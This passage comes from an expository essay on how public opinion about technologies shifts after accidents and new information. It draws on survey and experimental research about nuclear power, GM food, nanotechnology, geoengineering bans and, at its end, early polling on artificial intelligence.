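Earlier views help explain the exceptions. Greece received about half of West Germany's average dose but had one of the largest increases in opposition. Before the accident, as many as 30 percent of people in Greece and Yugoslavia had answered "don't know", compared with fewer than 5 percent in West Germany, Britain and the United States. Hohenemser and Renn think that undecided people who turn against nuclear power after an accident tend to remain opposed because they have no earlier opinion to return to, while some former supporters return to theirs once the danger seems to have passed. Yugoslavia fits this explanation, since it kept two-thirds of its increase after a year, but it had also received far more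 fallout than most of the other countries.

Trust in the authorities explains less of the change in opinion after Chernobyl than one might expect. In France, 63 percent thought their government was not telling the truth about the accident, but opposition to nuclear power rose modestly. In West Germany, about 60 percent found the federal government at least partly trustworthy, yet opposition rose sharply.

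Alarming news coverage did not drive the German reaction either. A study of the first two weeks of German reporting on Chernobyl found that 78 percent of reports mentioned radiation, but only 4 percent described it as a danger to people in Germany or elsewhere (summarized by Wolling and Arlt, 2014, in *Fukushima und die Folgen*).

Opposition to nuclear power can ease after an accident and then grow again. Verplanken (1989), in *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl*, questioned the same Dutch people two months before the accident and three times afterward. Their hostility to nuclear energy had risen after one month, eased after six, and reached its highest level in the four surveys at the end of 1987. Over that time, they came to see a catastrophe at a Dutch plant as increasingly likely. Their belief in the benefits of nuclear power declined only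 later.

Verplanken also found that people's accounts of whether they had changed their minds were a poor match for their actual answers. This is a reason to distrust polls that ask people directly whether their views have changed. After Three Mile Island, 42 percent of Americans said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, but many of them had probably opposed it already.

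### The same people before and after Fukushima

According to Infratest polls cited by Tiefenbach (2016), the share of Germans who favored a complete phase-out of nuclear power rose from 62 percent in August 2010 to 71 percent on March 14, 2011, three days after the tsunami.

Another German series seems to show a much larger swing, but its answer options changed. In 2009 and 2010, the Politbarometer survey asked whether to keep to an existing phase-out plan or go on using nuclear power, and up to 40 percent chose to go on. After Fukushima, only about 10 percent did (Meyer and Schoen 2015, *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*). By then the pollsters had added a third option, to shut the plants as fast as possible, and a majority chose it. The new option may have made the phase-out plan look like a compromise, attracting people who would earlier have chosen to go on. On a scale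 that did not change, from −5 (shut everything now) to +5 (build more), the average fell from about −1 to just below −2.

Wolling and Arlt had a better way to measure change, by luck. They had interviewed people in the state of Thuringia in the late summer of 2010 for a study of energy policy, and in May and June 2011 they reached 341 of them again. On a scale from 1 to 4, average agreement that the risk of continuing to use nuclear plants was too high rose from 2.9 to 3.2. Combining three questions about risk, they could also see how individuals had moved:

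| Change in how risky people thought nuclear power was | Share |
|---|---|
| Much less risky | 3% |
| Slightly less risky | 8% |
| About the same | 54% |
| Slightly more risky | 22% |
| Much more risky | 13% |

More than half had not noticeably changed their minds after two months of news about the reactor meltdowns. Siegrist and Visschers (2013) found a similar result in Switzerland in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, which surveyed the same 463 people in autumn 2010, March 2011 and October 2011. Acceptance fell moderately, and most people who had been relatively favorable before the accident remained so.

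Modest changes like these can produce a large swing in a poll. Suppose 100 people each have a score from 1 to 10, and anyone with 6 or more tells a pollster that they favor nuclear power. An accident then lowers everyone's score by a single point:

| People | Score before | Answer before | Score after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | Oppose | 2 | Oppose |
| 25 | 6 | Favor | 5 | Oppose |
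| 35 | 8 | Favor | 7 | Favor |

If support for nuclear power drops from 60 to 35 percent, a newspaper would be right to report a collapse. A researcher following the same people could also be right to report that their opinions moved only slightly on average and that their order from most to least favorable stayed the same. The size of the drop depends on how many people were close to the line between support and opposition beforehand.

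A panel study can also detect changes in opinion that separate polls miss. In Thuringia, 35 percent of respondents became more worried about risk and 11 percent became less worried, a total of 46 percent, but two separate polls would have shown only the net change. Some of these changes were probably random error. If all of the 11 percent were, then about 11 of the 35 percent may have been too, which would leave about 24 percent with a real change.

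The panels have weaknesses too. Wolling and Arlt first interviewed more than 500 people, and those who agreed to a second interview may have had firmer opinions than those who didn't.

Sex, age and concern for the environment partly explained who feared nuclear power in Thuringia in 2010, but they explained almost nothing about whose views changed after Fukushima. Views shifted by similar amounts among people of all kinds, much as Coppock found with persuasive messages. Wolling and Arlt attribute this to news coverage so uniform that nobody could avoid it. But they had no group that had missed the coverage, so they could not separate its effect from the accident's.

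In *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014) report interviews with 561 Swiss people about 15 months before Fukushima and 20 months after it. People saw somewhat more risk after the accident, but that did not explain which supporters had become opponents. Those who changed sides had mostly come to see fewer benefits. In Thuringia, too, 37 percent became more confident that other energy sources could replace nuclear power. It is uncertain which change came first, though, because people who turn against nuclear power for another reason may then play down its benefits.

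### Why Britain and Germany reacted differently

Britain is about as far from Fukushima as Germany is, but its public hardly reacted to the accident. *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power and Climate Change in Britain* (Poortinga, Pidgeon and colleagues, 2013) reports that the share of people fairly or very concerned about nuclear power fell from 54 percent in early 2010 to 47 percent in August 2011, five months after the accident, and was still 47 percent in March 2013. The share who were unconcerned was 43 percent in both 2010 and 2013, so the fall in concern reflected more people answering "don't know" or "no opinion" rather than growing confidence.

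In 2005, 26 percent of people surveyed in Britain chose the statement "Overall, I support nuclear power" and 37 percent chose one opposing it. By 2013, two years after Fukushima, supporters led by 32 percent to 29. Pidgeon and other researchers had warned in 2008 that Britain's "reluctant acceptance" of nuclear power would change dramatically after a major accident anywhere in the world. The warning turned out to be wrong, but it was reasonable, since many people backed nuclear power only when a question mentioned climate change or secure energy supplies.

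Trust may have mattered more after Fukushima than after Chernobyl. Poortinga and colleagues found that trust in the regulation of nuclear power held up fairly well in Britain. In Japan it had been low since a series of accidents in the 1990s and 2000s, and it collapsed in 2011. In *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Visschers and Siegrist (2013) studied a panel of 790 people in Switzerland and found that trust shaped how they judged both the risks and the benefits, before and after the accident.

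Political parties in Britain and Germany also behaved differently. British governments kept planning new reactors. In Germany, the Christian Democrats and Free Democrats had voted in October 2010 to keep reactors running longer, but after Fukushima they shut 7 of the country's 17 reactors almost at once and promised to close the rest by 2022. Wolling and Arlt counted the governing camp's statements on nuclear power in seven news outlets. The share of statements opposing longer use rose from 4 percent in the summer of 2010 to 75 percent in the spring of 2011.

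This reversal came too late to have caused much of the first jump in opposition, which Infratest recorded on the day the government announced its first steps. Most people also doubted the government's sincerity, with 72 percent telling pollsters in May that the change was not credible. Christian Democratic voters had moved further against nuclear power than any other party's supporters, and Meyer and Schoen argue that the government changed sides to avoid losing them. The reversal's main effect was probably on later opinion, because it left no large party to argue for nuclear power and win former supporters back.

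Something similar had happened in the Netherlands, which held an election less than a month after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986. The parties that had wanted new plants stopped calling for them, and opinion stayed at its new level for about a decade, according to Good Authority's *Nuclear accidents and support for nuclear power*.

### Decisions that outlast the mood

In February 2011, 51.2 percent of voters in the Swiss canton of Berne backed a new reactor to replace an old one. The Fukushima accident happened a month later, and in May the Swiss government decided to phase out nuclear power. If the accident had happened before the vote and turned 2 in 100 voters against the reactor, the proposal would have lost.

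The Swiss majority against nuclear power persisted, at least in the short run. Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic (2016), in *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, found that opinion became only slightly more favorable between 2012 and 2014. By then, news coverage of the benefits of nuclear power had returned to about its earlier level, but that was not enough to bring opinion back, and newspapers were still writing a good deal about the risks. In 2017 Swiss voters approved a law that banned new plants.

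Germany passed its nuclear phase-out law within four months of the Fukushima accident. In a June 2011 poll, 54 percent approved of both the bill and the speed of the decision. Tiefenbach found that worry about the environment rose after Fukushima and fell by about as much once the law had passed. Passing a law can therefore reduce the fear that led to it, while the law stays in force. When Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, after Russia had cut off most of Germany's gas supply, most Germans said in polls that the closure was a mistake.

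Referendums on nuclear power have had a more lasting effect in Italy than in Sweden. Swedes voted a year after Three Mile Island on three proposals, all of which included an eventual end to nuclear power, and parliament set 2010 as the date. Sweden still runs six reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and their government closed every plant. A later government tried to start again, but about 94 percent of those who voted in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, rejected the plan. Part of the reason for the difference is that Sweden had delayed most of its closures and could keep those reactors running, while Italy would have had to build new plants, which takes many years and gives opponents time to organize.

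### The recovery of the 2020s

In 2025, 61 percent of Americans favored using nuclear energy for electricity, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* That was 6 points more than in 2023 and 1 point below the record set in 2010, the year before Fukushima. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports a steeper rise on a different question. About six in ten adults wanted more nuclear plants in spring 2025, compared with 43 percent five years earlier.

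In the newest poll, from March 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 46 percent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 32 percent in 2019 and the highest share since Gallup began asking in 2013.

Many people must have changed their minds, because younger adults replacing older ones can't explain much of the 16-point rise in Pew's figure. About a tenth of the adult population is new every five years, so even if every new adult favored more plants and everyone who died had opposed them, the figure would have risen by only about 10 points.

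High energy prices may have helped raise support for nuclear power, but they fit only part of the polling record. Bisconti Research (2026), a firm that has long polled for the nuclear industry, finds that people who see energy as a serious national problem are more favorable to nuclear power. Gallup's measure of support also reached its low of 44 percent in 2016, when fuel was cheap. But support rose between 2023 and 2025, although gasoline cost less than it had in 2022. Gallup's *Energy* also reports no significant increase in worry about energy in polling after the Iran war began in 2026.

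American support for nuclear power has risen in both parties, but concern about climate change is a more believable reason for the rise among Democrats than among Republicans. Gallup says that Republicans and independents drove the recent rise and that it reflects openness to nuclear power as a low-emission source, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support*. Yet a majority of Republicans now want the country to prioritize oil, coal and gas, a reversal since 2020 (Pew Research Center, 2026), which makes it unlikely that they are turning to nuclear power to cut emissions.

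Party leaders' statements may explain why support rose in both parties. In 2020 the Democratic platform endorsed nuclear power for the first time in nearly fifty years, and Republican leaders already favored it. Voters in both parties then heard their own leaders support nuclear power, just as German voters in 2011 had heard theirs oppose it. No survey has tested this explanation directly, and politicians may have been following voters instead.

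Electricity demand from data centers, which house computers for artificial intelligence, has become a common argument for new reactors. This argument came too late to have started the recovery in support, which had already reached 57 percent in Pew's 2023 survey. Bisconti's surveys also suggest that perceived need alone doesn't explain changes in support. In 2026, 87 percent of Americans thought nuclear energy would be important for meeting the country's electricity needs, but that share had stayed steady for years while support rose and fell.

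ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025, Vol. V* (2025) reports that majorities still worry about health, safety and waste, though fewer people do than before, and that supporters cite reliable power, the economy and less pollution. It found 73 percent in favor of converting old coal plants to nuclear, but the question mentioned cleaner power, and ecoAmerica campaigns on climate change. Still, people who worry about nuclear power but support it for its benefits resemble the Swiss converts of 2011 in reverse.

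Worry matters more when the plant would be close to home. In March 2026, 45 percent of Americans favored "the construction of a nuclear energy plant in your area" and 53 percent opposed it, compared with 34 percent in favor and 63 percent against in 2001. Gallup (2026) found 56 percent of Republicans and 41 percent of Democrats in favor, a gap of 15 points. The gap between men and women was almost twice as wide, at 60 percent to 31 percent. Among people aged 55 and over, many of whom remember Chernobyl, 39 percent were in favor, compared with about half of younger adults.

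## Whether knowing more changes views of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and geoengineering

Most people had lived with nuclear power for years when the reactor accidents happened. But hardly anyone could describe genetic engineering, nanotechnology or solar geoengineering when these first came to public attention, so researchers could study whether people's views changed as they learned more.

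### A citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join a gene from one organism to the DNA of another, usually a bacterium. Critics feared that an altered bacterium could escape and make people ill. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two hearings that summer before overflowing audiences. At the second, it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later added another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

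The council also wanted a review board. The city manager decided not to mix supporters and opponents of the research with neutral residents on it, because he worried about antagonism. He asked the board only whether the experiments might harm public health in the city.

None of the members had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December they agreed that the research should go ahead if scientists followed the federal safety guidelines and some extra local rules.

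Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the council wrote the board's proposals into law in February 1977. Scientists could do experiments that needed the third of four levels of laboratory containment and a weakened strain of bacterium, but nothing more dangerous. A new five-member committee would oversee the work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, the best-known opponent of the research, voted for the law. The Harvard Crimson found that people on both sides admired the board, including the biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it.

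The board members evidently learned enough to write workable rules on a technical subject. It is unclear whether learning changed their minds, because nobody recorded their views beforehand. Cambridge Day also says that the supporters had the more polished argument. The board's question was narrow, so it did not have to decide whether scientists should alter living things at all, which facts about laboratory safety could not have settled.

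### The claim that opposition comes from ignorance

Many scientists and officials in the 1980s thought people opposed new technologies because they did not understand them, and would view them more favorably if they did. This idea became known as the deficit model. If it is right, people who know more science should be more favorable to technology.

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) used 193 national surveys from 40 countries to test whether people who know more about science view it more favorably. The surveys included short true-or-false quizzes with statements such as "Ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified tomatoes do". After allowing for age, sex and education, the link between quiz scores and attitudes averaged 0.08. This means a person who scores one standard deviation above average, higher than about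 84 percent of people, is 0.08 standard deviations more favorable than an average scorer. If half of average scorers approved of a technology, about 53 percent of those high scorers would.

The link depended on what the quiz and the attitude questions were about. These figures come from adding up the terms in their statistical model:

| Quiz subject | Attitude toward | Link |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
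| General science | Nuclear power | 0.12 |
| General science | Genetically modified food | 0.03 |
| General science | Environmental science | −0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | Genetically modified food | 0.07 |
| Biology and genetics | Environmental science | 0.12 |

General science knowledge was almost unrelated to people's views of genetically modified (GM) food, while knowledge of biology was slightly more closely related. Allum and colleagues conclude that knowledge matters most when it concerns the technology in question. The last row does not fit that conclusion well, because knowledge of biology was more strongly associated with liking environmental science than with liking GM food. Allum and colleagues call this result strange and do not explain it.

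The link between knowledge of science and attitudes to it is weak but widespread. Using a 2018 survey, *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive link in all but one of 144 countries. Only about a tenth of the variation in the link's size lay between countries.

But a correlation doesn't show that knowledge makes people favorable. A girl who likes science will probably choose more science classes and read more about it, so the liking could come before the knowledge.

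### Tomatoes without genes and labels for DNA

In a 2005 European Union survey, about 41 percent knew it was false that ordinary tomatoes have no genes while genetically modified ones do. The economists Brandon McFadden and Jayson Lusk later found that a third of Americans thought unmodified tomatoes had no genes. In the same survey, 84 percent wanted mandatory labels on food with genetically modified ingredients, and 80 percent wanted them on food that contains DNA, which nearly all food does. If the same people answered both questions, at least 64 percent wanted both labels.

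The DNA figure shows that many people will support a label without knowing what it would tell them. Some probably assumed that DNA must be an unusual ingredient if a researcher was asking about it, much as Germans guessed what an invented "Environmental Court" did. Commentators often treat the figure as proof that the demand for GM labels comes from ignorance, but a person can know that every tomato contains genes and still want to know which ones a company has altered.

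Few people mention GM labels unprompted. In 2013, William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University asked Americans what information they would like added to food labels, and 7 percent mentioned GM ingredients. When asked directly whether the law should require GM labels, 73 percent said yes.

Labels on GM food can also change attitudes without teaching people about genetics. After Vermont began requiring labels in 2016, opposition to GM food there fell by 19 percent relative to the rest of the country, according to a 2018 analysis by Jane Kolodinsky and Lusk. One possible reason is that people worry less about an ingredient they can avoid.

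### Opponents who know least and feel surest

In December 2017, researchers asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food, how well they understood it, and whether fifteen scientific statements were true. More than 90 percent reported at least some opposition. The strongest opponents scored lowest on the quiz but rated their own understanding highest.

With each step up a seven-point scale of opposition, quiz scores fell by an average of 1.35 points, on a scale from −45 to 45, and people's rating of their own understanding rose by an average of 0.26 points, on a scale from 1 to 7. Across the whole opposition scale, quiz scores fell by about 8 points and self-rated understanding rose by about 1.6. Self-rated understanding did not rise steadily, however, because people with almost no opposition also rated theirs fairly high.

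The researchers found the same pattern for gene therapy, which treats disease by changing a patient's genes, but no clear pattern for climate change. In France and Germany, stronger opponents of GM food also felt better informed, but their quiz scores were not lower by a statistically significant amount. In a larger European survey from 2005, stronger opponents scored lower in 20 of 25 countries. The correlation between scores and opposition was −0.16 in France and −0.18 in Germany, so knowledge accounted for only about 3 percent of the differences in opposition.

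One weakness is that the quiz and the self-rating covered different things. Most of the fifteen statements were about general science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. A farmer who has read for years about herbicides, seed patents and crop prices could reasonably say he understands GM food and still get the electron question wrong. The pattern did hold for the five statements on genetics, but none of the fifteen covered the economics or politics of GM crops.

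Simone Lackner and colleagues questioned the broader idea that the least informed are the most overconfident. In European surveys, they compared how often people answered wrongly with how often they said they didn't know. People who knew very little often said they didn't know, so by this measure overconfidence was greatest among people with a middling amount of knowledge, who also had the least favorable attitudes to science.

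People who wrongly believe they are well informed have little reason to look for more information. McFadden and Lusk found that people rated their own knowledge of GM food lower after trying to answer factual questions about it.

More knowledge may also divide people further on subjects where political parties disagree. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, people who know more science are more divided by politics or religion over stem-cell research and human evolution. They are not more divided over GM food, which makes it one of the better subjects to try teaching people about.

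### Five weeks of genetics

Earlier attempts to change people's minds about GM food by telling them it was safe or useful had left opinion more polarized. In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) tried explaining the science without saying whether the food was safe.

They recruited 231 American students for a five-week online course. For three of those weeks, a random half learned about genes, DNA and how scientists modify crops, while the others learned about nutrition. These are the averages for the 160 students in the main analysis:

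| Measure | Genetics group, before and after | Nutrition group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable attitude to GM food | 4.60 → 5.06 | 4.52 → 4.55 |
| Perceived risk of GM food | 3.67 → 3.07 | 3.64 → 3.52 |
| Correct answers out of 14 | 4.8 → 6.3 | 4.5 → 5.2 |

By the end, the two groups' attitudes differed by 0.41 standard deviations, with the average genetics student more favorable than about 66 percent of the nutrition group. The genetics students also became more willing to eat particular GM foods. Because students were assigned to the groups at random, the teaching must have caused most of the difference in attitudes, a conclusion that the surveys could not support.

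It is less certain that *knowledge* caused the improvement in attitudes. The genetics students' average quiz score rose by less than one correct answer more than the nutrition students' did, and they still got more than half of the quiz wrong. In an earlier survey by McPhetres and colleagues, people who knew more about GM food liked it more, but a gain that small would predict only about a fifth of the improvement seen in the experiment. The students may have learned things the quiz didn't test, warmed to the subject because it had become familiar, or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The quiz covered the benefits of GM food as well as the science, and McPhetres and colleagues chose course material that would help students answer it, so some of the teaching may have been less neutral than they intended.

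The experiment also stopped at week five, so it can't show whether the change lasted. Nobody asked the students about policy, and a student who is happier to eat a modified apple may still want it labeled.

In the survey, a preference for natural food predicted attitudes more than twice as strongly as knowledge of GM food did. Learning how scientists insert a gene gives people who value naturalness no reason to stop valuing it, and may even confirm that the food is unnatural. In another American survey, published in 2016, 71 percent of opponents of GM food said it should be illegal however large its benefits and small its risks. Edward Royzman and colleagues have since argued that most of these people were thinking of harmful consequences. If so, evidence about safety might still persuade them.

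### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

Nanotechnology means making and using materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, where they can behave differently from larger amounts of the same substance. In the mid-2000s, polls showed that the few Americans who had heard much about it were mostly favorable. Some researchers inferred that everyone else would come to favor it as they learned more.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this in December 2006 with about 1,850 Americans. They found the same difference in views as the polls. Among people who had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology, 81 percent thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 47 percent of everyone else. But people who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease, pornography and gay marriage. Learning about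 nanotechnology is unlikely to have reduced those other worries. It is more likely that people who worry little about such things also tend to read about new technology.

About 1,500 people read only a short definition before giving their opinion. A random group of about 350 also read two paragraphs. One listed possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers, cheaper energy and new treatments for disease. The other said that some of the particles might be harmful to breathe or damage the environment, and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy.

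Kahan and colleagues had also sorted people by their values. *Individualists* want society to leave people alone, and *communitarians* want it to look after them. *Hierarchs* are comfortable with differences in rank, and *egalitarians* are not. The researchers expected individualists and hierarchs to play down the dangers of industry, and communitarians and egalitarians to take them seriously. These are the average answers on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks):

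| Group | Definition only | Definition and both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The information did not change average opinion, but after reading the same text, the individualists became more favorable and the communitarians less favorable.

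The changes were small. A change of 0.16 is equivalent to 16 people in 100 moving one step along the scale. If the four types were evenly divided, the group that read both paragraphs had only about 90 people of each. Kahan and colleagues also used a lenient statistical test, checking for change only in the direction they expected. The split between individualists and communitarians easily passed that test, but the split between hierarchs and egalitarians barely passed. Black respondents moved more than any of the four types, from 2.32 to 2.02, so values were not the only influence on how people read the paragraphs.

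*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarizes a later experiment in which people read the same kinds of arguments from invented experts. They tended to agree with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever side that expert took. When people saw experts like themselves on both sides, the groups' views converged. In another experiment, emphasizing that nanotechnology could help against other dangers, such as arsenic in drinking water or biological weapons, made nanotechnology itself seem riskier, perhaps because it made people think about poison.

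Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power, though they thought good communication could prevent it. But in later General Social Survey data, views of nanotechnology did not divide along party lines. Politicians rarely argued about it, so most people never learned which side their own party was on. The experiments showed that people with different values could split over nanotechnology, but a lasting public split probably also requires leaders to take sides.

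### How a first opinion affects later facts

James Druckman and Toby Bolsen studied how people treat facts they learn after forming an opinion. On Election Day in 2008, they surveyed Illinois voters leaving the polls about GM food and carbon nanotubes, which are tiny, very strong cylinders of carbon. Some voters read that nanotubes could make energy cheaper, and others read that nanotubes might harm human health. Some versions of these arguments included a research finding, for example that nanotubes would double the efficiency of solar cells, or that mice injected with large amounts reacted as they do to asbestos.

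Druckman and Bolsen reported in 2011 that the arguments they tested changed people's opinions, but adding a research finding made the arguments hardly any more persuasive. People's general values mattered at least as much as their factual knowledge.

The researchers then showed new facts about nanotubes to some of the same people, most of whom had probably known nothing about nanotubes a few weeks earlier. Those who had formed an opinion, whether favorable or unfavorable, thought the facts that supported it were stronger, and they even saw neutral facts as support for it.

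Judging new evidence by existing beliefs can be reasonable. A doctor who has read fifty good studies of a drug is right to be suspicious of one that contradicts them. But these voters had read only a sentence or two, which the researchers had assigned to them at random.

People can resist some of these pressures if they know what to expect. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2015) reports experiments on nanotubes and on fracking, a method of extracting gas by breaking up rock underground. Scientific agreement influenced people's opinions more if they had first been warned that others might politicize the science.

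### When a corrected fact changes a policy view

Researchers have often corrected a false belief without changing the policy view that seemed to rest on it. The clearest experiments concern immigration and welfare rather than technology. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In seven survey experiments over eleven years, Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin told random groups the true figure. Those groups lowered their estimates, but their views on immigration barely changed.

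When correcting a belief doesn't change a view, the usual explanation is that the belief was never the reason for the view. A man who dislikes immigration may say there are too many immigrants, and guess a high number when asked how many there are. Correcting his guess won't make him dislike immigration less. Other people accept a fact but don't apply it. In 1946, Americans expected other countries to get the atomic bomb but reasoned as though they never would.

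Learning facts sometimes changes people's policy views. In experiments that Martin Gilens published in 2001, Americans who learned that the crime rate had fallen were less likely to want more spending on prisons. Those who learned that foreign aid took less than one cent of every dollar in the federal budget were less likely to want to cut it. In both cases, the fact bore directly on the spending people were asked about. James Kuklinski and colleagues found that giving people a list of facts about welfare had no effect on their opinions. But opinions did change when the researchers made the connection obvious by asking people how much of the budget went to welfare and how much should, then immediately telling them the true share.

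A rough formula shows why even a good correction may seem to fail:

change in support = share who are mistaken × share of them who accept the correction × share of those whose policy view depended on the mistake

Suppose that 33 percent of people think ordinary tomatoes have no genes, that 60 percent of them believe a scientist who tells them otherwise, and that 20 percent of those wanted GM labels only because of the mistake. Support for labels would fall by 0.33 × 0.60 × 0.20, or about 4 percentage points. Many experiments would miss a change that small and report that the correction had no effect. (The formula also assumes that nobody moves the other way.)

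Correcting a mistake should change opinion most when the mistake is common, people trust whoever corrects it, and they have no other reason for their view. Most people who oppose GM food do have other reasons. In a 2018 survey, 73 percent of people with concerns about it gave safety or health as their main reason, and learning that all tomatoes have genes doesn't show that a new GM variety is safe.

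### Chemtrails and the state bans on geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means deliberately cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The best-known proposal is to have aircraft spread fine particles high in the atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Nobody has done this on a scale that could measurably change the climate.

Only 8 percent of about 3,000 people in the United States, Canada and Britain could correctly define "geoengineering" in a survey that Ashley Mercer, David Keith and Jacqueline Sharp published in 2011. Early research suggested that it might appeal especially to conservatives. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, by Kahan and others, starts from the theory that people with individualistic values dismiss environmental risks that might justify restricting industry. Geoengineering offers them a technological answer instead.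 In the paper's experiment with about 3,000 Americans and English people, those who first read about geoengineering were less divided by their values over the evidence for climate change than those who first read about limits on emissions.

American conservatives have since led the campaign to ban geoengineering. They had heard about it in a different way, partly through the false belief in "chemtrails". Jet engines produce water vapor, which freezes in cold air and leaves a white line behind the plane. In damp air the line can spread and last for hours. Believers say these lines are chemicals that the government or others are secretly spraying. In 2016, 76 of 77 atmospheric scientists and geochemists told researchers they had seen no evidence of such a program.

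In a 2016 survey, about 10 percent of Americans thought it was "completely true" that the government was secretly spraying harmful chemicals from aircraft, and another 20 to 30 percent thought it "somewhat true". Dustin Tingley and Gernot Wagner, who analyzed the survey, found no difference between the parties. They also found that about 60 percent of what people wrote about geoengineering on social media was conspiratorial, so someone who first looked up the word there was more likely to read about secret spraying than about a proposal scientists were still debating.

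Tennessee passed the first state ban in April 2024, prohibiting anyone from releasing chemicals or equipment into the air "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". The law does not mention chemtrails, but its sponsors, Senator Steve Southerland and Representative Monty Fritts, wrote into the bill that the federal government might conduct such experiments, possibly in Tennessee. Senator Frank Niceley, who supported them, told the Senate that on some days the sky looked as if angels had been playing tic-tac-toe, and that he had photographs of X's over his house.

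Florida's law, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed in June 2025, has a similar ban but much heavier penalties, making a violation a felony with a fine of up to $100,000. Airports must report aircraft that carry weather-modification equipment, and the state's environmental department must give the public a way to report suspicious activity. Senator Ileana Garcia, the sponsor, said that senators regularly received complaints about condensation trails and that she wanted to separate fact from fiction. She also objected to people putting substances into the air without good data on their effects, an argument that does not depend on believing in chemtrails.

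Louisiana passed its ban, sponsored by Senator Mike Fesi, the same month. It too applies to releases meant to change the weather, the climate or sunlight, and it requires the state's environmental department to record reports from the public. Representative Kimberly Landry Coates, who presented the bill in the House, was more explicit than Garcia, telling members that aircraft were spreading aerosols high overhead and that people could see the lines and tell they were not normal clouds.

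None of these laws would stop the trails that believers see behind airliners, because airlines do not fly to change the temperature or dim the sun. The bans do apply to real activities, such as a company's release of sulfur dioxide from balloons, or cloud seeding, in which aircraft release particles to encourage rain. Someone who does not believe in chemtrails could support the bans because the side effects of cooling the planet are uncertain, or because they think one state or company should not make that decision for everyone.

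Correcting the false belief might therefore do little to reduce support for a ban. People who think chemtrails are at least somewhat true make up only 30 to 40 percent of the public, so even if all of them favored a ban, a majority would also need people who don't believe in chemtrails. Someone who learned that the white lines are ice might reasonably conclude that a ban on spraying would do no harm, and still support it.

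The belief probably mattered more to how the bans reached the legislatures. Most people rarely think about geoengineering, but someone who thinks the government is poisoning the air has a strong reason to call her senator. Garcia's account of the complaints fits this. In July 2025 the federal Environmental Protection Agency explained on its website what contrails are and said the government was not using them to change the weather, but all three states had already passed their laws.

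## How people have formed views of artificial intelligence since 2018

In 2018, few people had knowingly seen artificial intelligence (AI) at work, so their opinions of it depended largely on what they read and heard, as opinions of solar geoengineering still do. By early 2026, about half of American adults were using chatbots.

### Opinion before the chatbots

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults between June 6 and 14, 2018, and published the results the next year. They worked at GovAI, a research center then at the University of Oxford, and the polling firm YouGov did the fieldwork. Respondents read a definition of AI and five uses of it, chosen at random from a list that included translating and diagnosing disease. According to GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, 41 percent then supported developing it, 22 percent opposed it, 28 percent were neutral and 10 percent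 didn't know. Support was 57 percent among people with four-year college degrees and 29 percent among those with a high school education or less.

Many people did not recognize AI in products they used. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, most knew that virtual assistants and driverless cars relied on it, but most did not tick Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix recommendations. The survey probably understates what they knew, because some people were skimming the list. When Zhang and Dafoe asked another random group which products used *robotics*, only 68 percent ticked industrial robots.

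The respondents did not consider AI an urgent danger. Zhang and Dafoe asked each of them to rate five global risks from a list of fifteen, each of which could seriously harm a tenth of the world's population. Respondents rated AI among the less likely and less harmful risks. But their average answers implied that about eight of the fifteen would happen within ten years, so many people were probably picking numbers near the middle of the scale. Later in the same survey, 12 percent expected the outcome of high-level machine intelligence to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and another 21 percent expected it to be bad on balance. These people may have expected the harm to come after more than ten years, or they may have had no settled view and responded to the mention of extinction.

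### Concern rose once, while use kept rising

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Pew Research Center has the longest yearly record of how the public has responded since. In the table below, the awareness figures come from *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the figures on use from their *Americans and AI 2026*, and the last two columns from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

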